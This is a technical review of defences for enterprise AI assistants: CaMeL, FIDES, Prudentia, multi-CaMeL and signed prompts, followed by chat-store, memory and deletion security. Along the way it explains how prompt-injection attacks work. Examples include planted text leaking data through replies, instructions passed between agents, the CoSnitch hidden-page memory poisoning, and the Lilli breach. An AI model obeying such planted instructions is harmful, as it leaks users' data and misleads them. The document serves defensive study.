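*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why CaMeL needs both the plan and the tags. The fixed plan stops planted text from adding an action, such as deleting a file. But without the tags, the interpreter would carry out the planned action with the wrong address. Even with the tags, planted text could cause the minutes to be sent to Ines, because she is allowed to read them, but not to anyone outside the company.

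Whether a plan is allowed to run depends on the policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar example in which a plan extracts Bob's address from messages in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. Their policy forbids sending a direct message to any address taken from untrusted text, so their software rejects the plan even when the address is correct and the message contains nothing secret. Under that policy, Tom would have to type Bob's address himself.

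The same method can calculate Tom's commission. The isolated model extracts the order size as a number, and the plan applies the commission rate to it. Planted text could supply a false number and so give Tom a wrong answer, but it couldn't make the assistant send the commission plan to the buyer.

### FIDES: two labels on every item

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft researchers. Information-flow control is an older technique for tracking where data comes from and limiting where it can go. In FIDES, each item carries a trust label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. Anything the assistant produces from several items is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people permitted to read all of them may read it.

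The commission plan is trusted, and HR and Sales may read it. The buyer's email is untrusted, and its readers are Tom and the buyer. For an answer based on both, the labels combine like this:

(T, {HR, Sales}) ⊔ (U, {Tom, buyer}) = (U, {Tom})

The symbol ⊔ means "combine and keep the stricter labels". Tom is the only person in both groups of readers. FIDES has two basic rules. Actions with consequences require trusted inputs, and every recipient must be allowed to read what the assistant sends.

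| What the assistant tries to do with the result | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show Tom his commission | Allowed | Tom may read both sources |
| Email the calculation to Ines | Blocked | Ines may not read the buyer's email |
| Email the calculation to the buyer | Blocked | The buyer may not read the commission plan |
| Enter the order in the sales system | Blocked | The order size comes from untrusted text |

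The last row is inconvenient, because entering customers' orders is part of Tom's job.

If the assistant applied these labels to everything in its context, a single outside email would prevent it from taking any consequential action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, and gives the planning model only their names. CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, but the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time and may open a variable if it needs to. Opening one makes the context untrusted and limits what the assistant may do afterwards.

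As a middle course, FIDES can give the planning model a limited answer drawn from untrusted data. Suppose Tom asks the assistant to add a meeting to his calendar if one of his emails requests it. The planning model needs only a yes or no, which an isolated model can provide after reading the emails. A policy may allow that answer into a trusted context because one bit can hardly contain an instruction. A second query then extracts the date and participants, which go into the calendar without passing through the planning model. An outsider could still invent a meeting, but couldn't get the assistant to do anything else.

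### Attacks stopped and work left undone

Both designs have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in a workplace suite, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's strongest fixed attacks. The attack counts below exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

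| Agent | Successful attacks | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The label policies stopped every attack even without FIDES's variables. Adding the variables raised the average share of tasks completed under those policies from 42% to 50%. An ordinary agent without the policies completed 84%, which makes it hard to accept Costa and colleagues' description of the overall loss as modest. The benefit of variables depends heavily on the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, because o1 handled variables better.

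The zero also depends on how the researchers chose the trust labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That gives a clean test of whether the software enforces its labels, but a company doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from.

Newer tests of CaMeL show a similar pattern. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and tested five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for cooperating agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

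GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the model immune, since the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks and other studies have broken every leading model they tested. Still, the result changes the case for using CaMeL with a strong model, because a company's assistant would complete fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

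The added response time and token use are less clear. Costa and colleagues say that each question to the isolated model adds a step, which increases both, but they hadn't optimised this. CaMeL also creates work for developers, who must describe exactly what every tool returns because the planning model writes its program before it sees any results.

### Asking the user less often

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that it is unfair to compare these designs with an unprotected agent. A company that takes security seriously wouldn't let an unprotected agent send money or delete files without asking someone first. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy.

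Using the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals. FIDES finished 50%, and Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planning model plans around the policies, finished 59%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, and then treats that text as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Otherwise, it would need ten approvals.

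Endorsement saves time but concentrates the risk in one decision. If Tom endorses the buyer's email and it contains text he can't see, he endorses the hidden text too. The experiments couldn't reveal this weakness because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. They leave the design of the approval screen to later work but suggest that it should show each item's labels and origin.

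### Instructions that pass from one agent to another

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if both agents use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent collected details of job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database.

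The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as data and did not change their plans. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The ServiceNow ticket attack exploited much the same weakness.

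Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately always leaves this gap in a system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of stored values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model can't access the stored values. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

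### Prompts with a signature and a history

In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose using cryptography to record where instructions come from. An agent working on a large request writes smaller prompts for itself and for other agents. In their design, each prompt carries a digital signature, a link to the prompt it came from and a copy of the user's original request. If someone later alters the prompt, the signature no longer matches.

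Each prompt also inherits limits. It may use a resource only if the earlier prompt, the tool and the company all allow it, and a ban from any of them applies to every later prompt:

allowed(new) = allowed(earlier) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(company)

denied(new) = denied(earlier) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(company)

The context gets similar protection. Each update belongs to a named user or agent, and the software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from the previous hash, the signed request and the new result. Inserting or removing an earlier entry changes every later hash.

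Suppose Tom's request lets the assistant read the buyer's email and the commission plan and send email, but bans HR files. If planted text leads the agent to write a prompt asking for the salary review, the software rejects the prompt, however the attacker worded the text. But a prompt to email the commission plan to the buyer would use only resources that Tom's request allows. The agent would sign that prompt with its own valid key, and the history would correctly trace it back to Tom.

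As with a token, a valid signature doesn't prove that the user wanted the action. Rajagopalan and Rao suggest that a model could compare each new prompt with the original request, but that would bring back a check that can make mistakes. They say that breaking their defences means breaking the cryptography. That is true of altered prompts and inherited bans, but the commission plan could leak with the cryptography intact. They also report detecting 100% of representative attacks in six categories with no false alarms. However, Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform they used, and a perfect score on chosen examples is weak evidence that the defences would catch attacks that stay within the permitted resources.

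### Whether a fixed plan can send a secret to the wrong person

Bhatt and colleagues object that CaMeL doesn't stop the leak in their email-reply case. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan, because the revenue figure leaves inside the reply that Alice asked for. They add that the attacker can get past CaMeL's policies by disguising the figure as something ordinary, such as a date.

They are right about the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses a similar case, in which an assistant with access to private notes answers an email. In the plain dual-LLM pattern, planted text can make the isolated model quote the notes in the reply, which the assistant then sends as planned. In a version with CaMeL-style tags, the isolated model's answer is tagged private if anything it read was private, so a check on the tags can stop the reply.

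The disguise shouldn't defeat this check, because the interpreter records that the model read a document Bob may not open, rather than searching the text for a revenue figure. That record stays the same even if the model writes the figure as a date. Bhatt and colleagues' point about disguise is therefore a strong argument against filters that read the finished text, but a weak one against tags.

However, the policy has to include the check, and sometimes it doesn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any such policies, so their results cover only attacks on the plan. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if either the decision to send it came from a trusted context or every recipient may read it. Alice's request for a reply is trusted, which meets the first condition, so Bob gets the revenue unless the policy also requires a trusted message body. Costa and colleagues defend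 this kind of policy on the grounds that a disclosure in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional", but Alice didn't intend to send the revenue when she asked for a reply.

A company can close this gap by always requiring that every recipient be allowed to read the data. This is close to Bhatt and colleagues' rule, except that the software checks when the data is sent instead of before the search. The assistant could then use the revenue in a summary for Alice but refuse to email it to Bob.

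Even a strict rule about recipients leaves several ways for information to get out or do harm:

- **Visible choices.** Suppose the assistant accepts a supplier's invitation only if the restructuring notes don't mention the supplier's contract. The supplier learns something from a refusal, although no text from the notes has left the company. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave such leaks out of their guarantee, because preventing them would rule out almost any visible action after the assistant has read something secret.
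- **Answers on the screen.** FIDES by default treats a reply to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, displaying a reply was enough to send data out, so a company would have to treat the display as another recipient or stop it from loading outside content.
- **A forged request.** CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's message. SearchLeak put the attacker's text exactly there.
- **Too much for the right person.** Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, point out that fixed rules about connections can block an unapproved destination but can't stop an agent from oversharing with an approved one. A medical detail may be appropriate for a health service but not for a restaurant booking. They propose checking the sender, recipient, task and labels each time data moves, which would require someone to define what each task needs.

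### Who writes the labels

Strict labels also block legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Some of the others failed because the model wrote a poor plan, but the policies blocked at least 17 harmless tasks. In the FIDES tests, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. A design that forbids following instructions in untrusted text will fail at such tasks however good the model is, unless someone approves the file or the action.

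The labels can also be stricter than the content requires. If the isolated model drafts a reply after reading five of Alice's emails, one of which Bob may not see, then Bob may not see the draft either, even if it uses nothing from that email. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which sources influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone. This can give a less restrictive label but requires more computation.

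Someone has to supply the labels. Companies already have some of the confidentiality information in their ACLs, though the label on the restructuring notes would include their owner's mistake. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but acknowledge that people may have shared the message more widely.

Trust is harder to label because most companies have never recorded it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose description is trusted only if the user wrote it. If Tom pasted a paragraph from the buyer's email into an internal report, a label based on the file's author would mark the buyer's words as trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could raise a document's trust label after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee, and EchoLeak's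 email got past a classifier of this kind.

Each tool also needs a policy. Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 security policies for four small simulated workplaces in CaMeL's version of AgentDojo. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks a plan against such rules before the assistant runs any of it, which avoids wasting work on a plan the interpreter would later block. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 policies. Most of the others depended on facts available only while the plan was running, such as who could open a shared file.

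Developers can already use some of these ideas in products. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The documentation describes labels for public data, private data and data tied to a user's identity. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. These releases help companies that build their own agents, but someone still has to decide which sources to trust and which actions need protection.

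Google says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the actions the main model proposes. Because the critic is itself a model, it doesn't offer the fixed guarantee that CaMeL's interpreter does.

Labelling is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to these agents but leaves out CaMeL's security policies. It restricts the queries the planner can send to the isolated model and adds redundant checks on the answers.

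### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully fixed. He advises companies to be wary of any product whose maker claims to "stop" it. Kolluri and colleagues write that information-flow policies "provably eliminate" prompt injection attacks by design, if the labels and policies are correct.

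David C is writing about the model itself, and describes detection, training and marking as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks. CaMeL and FIDES don't contradict him, because planted text can still fool their isolated models into giving a wrong address or an empty summary. The proof concerns what the surrounding software then allows. David C also recommends safeguards of this kind, which don't depend on a model, and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on them.

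The condition about correct labels and policies matters more in a company than in a proof, because an administrator has to make sure the labels on millions of files are right rather than assume it. "Eliminate" is a fair word for attacks that need an action the policy forbids, but it is misleading for a wrong order size, a mislabelled file or a leak that the policy permits. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

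He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If the whole assistant followed this rule, Tom would get no answer about his commission, because the buyer is not allowed to open the commission plan. CaMeL in effect applies the rule only to the isolated model, which reads the buyer's email and has no tools. The planning model keeps Tom's access and never sees the email.

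## Stored conversations and memory: who can read them, alter them and delete them

CaMeL and FIDES control what an assistant does with text while it works on a request. The system then stores much of that text, and a later request can bring it back into the context. Suppose Tom asks what commission he would earn on the buyer's order. Besides his question and the answer, the system may keep a summary of the conversation, his record from the payroll system and a lasting memory that he handles this buyer. It may also log the searches, documents and tool calls involved.

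The assistant's system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model, also have to be stored somewhere.

A chat store can be more sensitive than the documents behind it. It gathers passages from many files, often without their ACLs. Users' questions also reveal plans that nobody has put in a document. If Ines asks how to word dismissal letters for the Leeds office, anyone who reads her question could infer that the office is closing.

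Companies often keep more conversation data than the assistant needs. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes exposed databases containing more than 4 terabytes of unencrypted data, including home addresses, repair details and voice recordings. An ordinary configuration mistake caused the exposure, but the company made it much larger by logging every interaction.

### When access ends in the middle of a conversation

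In an example of context accumulation, Tom asks in turn 1 of a chat how his bonus works, and the search adds the commission plan to the context. Before turn 5, HR removes the Sales group from the plan's ACL. In turn 5, Tom asks what he would earn on a €50,000 order. Permission trimming would now block the plan, but its text is still in the chat history.

Removing retrieved text from the context is useful even after Tom has read the answer, because the context usually contains more than the answer showed him. In turn 1 he may have learned only his own rate, while the retrieved passage also listed his manager's.

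| Method | What happens in turn 5 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check permissions again at every turn | The software removes the plan's text from the history | It has to know the source of every passage and answer |
| Store references in place of text | The software tries to fetch the plan again, and the permission check refuses | Every turn needs new lookups |
| End the session | The plan's text is gone, if the session ended before turn 5 | Tom loses the useful history too |

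Repeated checks needn't be slow. If each turn brings in three documents, the software has 57 earlier sources to check at turn 20. OGX evaluated one policy in less than a millisecond, so 57 evaluations would add less than 57 milliseconds, plus one call to the sign-in service. Live lookups in a system such as SharePoint would take longer.

Text that the model wrote itself is harder to deal with. The answer in turn 1 repeats part of the plan, and the answer in turn 2 may build on it. Under the FIDES rule for combining labels, Tom should lose both answers along with the plan, which could leave gaps in the conversation. References don't solve this, because an answer has no original that the software can fetch again. But they do reduce the number of documents a thief gets by copying the chat store, and they ensure that the assistant always works from the current version of a file.

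Ending the session is the simplest method. If sessions last at most an hour, no revoked document stays in the history for longer than that. But the software also has to delete the summary and anything it saved to memory, or the next session will start with the same text.

Arceo and Narsing propose storing each tenant's conversations separately and checking authorisation at every turn. When OGX reads stored data, it applies its access rules to the user's current attributes, which should stop another company from opening Tom's chat. But Tom owns the chat, so the rules would let him open it and read the commission plan's text inside. Arceo and Narsing don't explain whether the check at each turn also covers individual passages in a conversation, and none of their six experiments removed a user's access mid-conversation.

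The rules also accept a shared team or project as grounds for access, so Tom's colleagues could qualify to read his chat if the software stored it with the Sales team's attributes. A company that wants private chats should therefore test whether one account can read another's chats when both belong to the same team.

### The breach of McKinsey's assistant

Everyone's chats are at risk if an intruder can reach the database directly. In February 2026, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall reached the database of Lilli, an assistant that the consultancy McKinsey had built for its staff and used since 2023, without a login. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 of model use.

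CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that 22 of Lilli's more than 200 API endpoints didn't require sign-in, and that one of them passed part of a request to the database as a command. This flaw is SQL injection, an older kind of attack that David C contrasts with prompt injection. CodeWall says its agent could read and change the whole production database.

| What CodeWall says was within reach | Number |
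|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored unencrypted | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Document passages prepared for search | 3.68 million |
| System prompts and model configurations | 95 |

Another flaw exposed the search histories of individual employees, which showed what they were working on. CodeWall says Lilli receives more than 500,000 prompts a month. At that rate, the 46.5 million messages appear to be everything since the launch, so McKinsey seems to have deleted very little.

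CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected connection points the next day. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else.

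The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because CodeWall describes what an intruder could have reached, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found someone had accessed. In its statement, McKinsey doesn't dispute the number of messages or mention the system prompts.

Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that CodeWall claimed to have accessed a list of 728,000 file names, but a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored separately and "never at risk". CodeWall mentions download links as well as names but doesn't say that it opened any files. The safest reading is that the names were exposed but the contents may not have been. A consultancy's file names can still reveal a lot, since one might contain a client's name and the word "merger".

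CodeWall was looking for customers when it published its article, and its founder told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. But he also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the article before publication, which makes serious errors less likely.

### Why prompts and chats need separate write permissions

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats. CodeWall says an intruder could have rewritten the prompts with a single request, although it doesn't report changing any.

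A changed system prompt can do more damage than a planted email because it shapes every answer the assistant gives, while the email affects only people whose assistant retrieves it. CaMeL and FIDES also treat the system prompt as trusted, so they would handle an intruder's changes as the developer's instructions. Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the breach came from classic software failures but that nobody was discussing the writable prompts. Someone who controlled them could change how Lilli answered every employee without the employees noticing.

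CodeWall warns that a rewritten prompt could make an assistant ignore access controls. This applies only to controls written as instructions in the prompt, not to permission trimming.

An assistant has to write to its chat store all day, because every question adds a turn, but it has no need to edit its own system prompts. The login that the chat program uses should therefore be able to read the prompts and not change them. A sensible division for all the stored material would look like this:

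| Stored item | Who may read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat turns | The user, and the assistant when it works for that user | The assistant may add turns but not rewrite old ones |
| Cached tool results | The assistant, for the same user | Nobody, and they expire quickly |
| Long-term memory | The user and the assistant | The user, or the assistant with the user's approval |
| System prompts | The assistant and its developers | Developers, after a colleague approves the change |
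| Logs | Auditors | Nobody, because the software can only add entries |

With these permissions, Lilli's flaw would not have let an intruder rewrite the prompts. It could still have exposed the 46.5 million messages, because the chat program's login has to be able to read chats. To protect the messages, the database itself would have to check which user each request is for, or the company would have to encrypt each user's chats with a different key.

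CodeWall also says that an altered prompt leaves no trace in the logs. That depends on the set-up, since many databases have an optional feature that records every change. OGX has a service that keeps earlier versions of prompts, which would help a company restore the right one. A version history doesn't stop an intruder who can add a new version, but the orchestrator could refuse any prompt without a valid digital signature, as in Rajagopalan and Rao's design, provided that the signing key is kept outside the database.

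### CoSnitch: instructions planted in memory

An attacker can also get the model to change what an assistant stores, without breaking into the database. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) is a chain of three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis, which also found SearchLeak, disclosed it on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10 and says Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

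CoSnitch did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product, according to United Nations University's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out*. This is easy to miss in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), which warns of data theft from enterprises. The consumer product still matters to a company if employees use it for work or connect it to accounts that hold work email.

Two of the flaws let a link run a request automatically and send data out, much as SearchLeak did. The third altered Copilot's memory. Varonis hid text in a web page, and when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, the model treated the hidden text as an instruction and saved part of it to its memory for that user. The user received an ordinary summary, but the saved instruction influenced every new conversation from then on.

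Changing the password, signing out everywhere and setting up the device again left the planted memory in place. Those steps shut out someone with a stolen login, but here the attacker no longer needed access. Memories also had no expiry date, so the planted one stayed until the user found it in the settings and deleted it. In one demonstration, Varonis planted a memory that made Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. An employee who relied on that answer might leave the vulnerability unpatched.

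The researchers found the automatic link by asking Copilot why such a link was impossible. Its answer included an undocumented setting that made it possible. A model can leak facts about its own safeguards just as it can leak company secrets, so those safeguards shouldn't depend on secrecy.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, about eight months before the fix, and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it. That is only mildly reassuring for the memory flaw, because Varonis also says that a planted memory produced no log entry that security software would flag. Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026) points out that software on an employee's laptop wouldn't catch the memory change either, because it happens in Microsoft's cloud and the software can detect only a connection to the provider.

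The enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a similar weakness. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a hostile document could add or delete Copilot's memories until Microsoft fixed this in December 2025.

Outsiders have also tried to plant memories in practice. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had checked links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to influence an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt that asked it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies, including one that sold security products, were real businesses promoting themselves.

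Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says the results varied between assistants and over time. But the attempts show that memory poisoning appeals to marketers as well as criminals. If Tom clicked such a button on a supplier's site in March and asked the assistant in June which supplier to use, he might get a biased recommendation and have no reason to connect it to the click.

### Who may write to memory

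Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can view their saved memories in the settings, delete individual entries or turn the feature off. These controls help only users who think to check their settings, so it is better to control what enters the memory.

Embrace The Red recommends that an assistant save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it. Otherwise, the assistant should suggest the memory and wait for the user's approval. For example, if Tom types a request to remember that he prefers short answers, the assistant can save that immediately. If the assistant generates a memory after reading the buyer's email, it would show Tom the proposed text before saving it.

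This rule works only if the software can identify what Tom typed. The promotional buttons, like SearchLeak's link, put their instruction into the box where he normally writes. Waiting for him to submit the text may not be enough, particularly if it opens with a useful request and ends with an instruction to remember something. Showing the proposed memory separately from the summary would make it harder to overlook.

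A stricter rule would block all memory changes once a conversation contains outside text. It would have stopped the hidden web page, but it would also inconvenience Tom, who often learns things worth remembering from customers' emails. As a compromise, the software could save such facts with a label showing their source and treat them as untrusted whenever they return to the context. Under the FIDES rules, a fact from the buyer's email could help answer a question but couldn't trigger a payment.

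Memories need confidentiality labels too. An assistant might remember from the commission plan that Tom's commission rate rises once his sales pass a certain total. If HR removes his access to the plan, the software should also withhold that memory from him.

A company also needs a record of changes to memory. Embrace The Red quotes Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, which says that memory actions in the enterprise version of Copilot create no entries in Purview's audit log, although the memory feature is on by default. An administrator investigating strange advice from Copilot could see what it remembered about a user but couldn't use that log to find out when the memory appeared or what had caused it.

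### Burn-After-Use: deleting the conversation

Nobody can steal or alter conversation data that the system no longer keeps. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that gives each department its own copy of the model and its own database. The software deletes documents, chat history and other session data when the user ends the session or it times out.

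Zhang and colleagues first tested for leaks between departments. They made 35 attempts to enter departments' databases with guessed or leaked passwords, and two succeeded. They also examined 20 log entries that a department could see and found leaked data in two. They report a combined success rate of 92% for the defences, but the number of break-ins is a poor measure of how much data is at risk, because one working password opens a whole database. The paper's main scenario has only three departments, so if the password tests used the same three, two of the three databases were breached.

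The logs leaked data even though the models and databases were separate. Departments often share one logging system because administrators want to see all faults in one place. Unless that system applies the same permissions as the chats, it can expose one department's data to another.

The second set of tests checked whether deletion worked when something went wrong.

| Situation | Attempts | Failures | Success rate |
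|---|---|---|---|
| The application crashes before it deletes local files | 30 | 3 | 90% |
| The network or server fails during deletion | 30 | 4 | 87% |
| Someone captures the screen | Not measured | Half assumed | 50% |
| The deletion timer runs late or not at all | 10 | 2 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues average the four rates to get 76.75%. That figure is hard to interpret because the screen-capture rate is their own estimate, and no deletion program can stop someone from photographing a screen. Excluding screen capture, deletion worked in 61 of 70 attempts (87%). About one attempt in eight still left data behind, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of "complete session ephemerality".

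None of those nine failures required an attacker. In the tested application, the user's device asks the server only once to delete its copy. If the connection drops at that moment, the server does not receive the request and keeps the copy. A more reliable design would give every session an expiry time on the server and have the server retry the deletion until it is confirmed. The application needs to make a similar check on the local files when it restarts after a crash.

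For public chat services, where a company can't control deletion, Zhang and colleagues suggest encrypting a document with a key that expires:

K = H(seed ‖ T ‖ context ID)

H is a hash function, the seed is a secret random value, T is the permitted period, and the context ID identifies the session. They say the document becomes unreadable after T, even if the provider keeps a copy. But this only works if the software destroys the seed on time, because anyone who still has the seed, T and the context ID can calculate the same key later. The model also can't summarise encrypted text, so somebody has to decrypt the document first, and the provider could log the readable version.

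Destroying an encryption key is more useful on a company's own servers. If the software encrypts each stored conversation with a separate key, deleting that key makes every encrypted copy of the conversation unreadable, including copies in old backups. This works only if no readable copy exists elsewhere, such as in a log.

### Records that a company has to keep

A company can't always delete its stored conversations. US securities rules require brokers to keep many business communications for at least three years, and a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, which can include chats. But European data-protection law, which can apply to the same conversations, forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

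According to Zhang and colleagues, consumer chat services keep conversations long term and use them to improve models, while services for developers keep data briefly for purposes such as fixing faults. Their comparison doesn't include retention periods, so a company would need to find the exact ones in its contract before promising anyone that a chat has been deleted.

Security investigations also depend on records. McKinsey's statement about client data would have been worth little without evidence for investigators to examine. Burn-After-Use deletes the session's logs along with the conversation, so a company that used it might be unable to tell whether an intruder had read anything. Products that keep logs can also miss events. The Register's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass* reports a flaw, found in July 2025 and since fixed, that let Copilot summarise files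 without an audit entry.

These demands are easier to reconcile if the company separates what the assistant can use from what it keeps as a record. Suppose Tom's chats disappear from the assistant after 30 days, while a sealed copy stays in an archive for three years. The assistant has no login for the archive, so an old copy of the commission plan can't return to Tom's context, and a planted instruction can't influence new answers. Lawyers and investigators can open the archive only if a colleague approves and the access is logged.

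The archive would be as attractive to an intruder as Lilli's database was, so it should contain as little as the law allows. For many purposes, it would be enough to record who asked, which version of each document the assistant used, which permission checks passed and what the assistant changed. If the company keeps old versions of its files, an investigator could then rebuild most of the context from them. The rebuilt context won't explain every bad answer, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Where the exact wording matters, as with financial advice, the company has to keep the conversation itself.

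The deletion program must also check for legal holds, which are orders to preserve particular records. If it can't reach the list of holds, it should postpone the deletion, because it can't recover a deleted chat.
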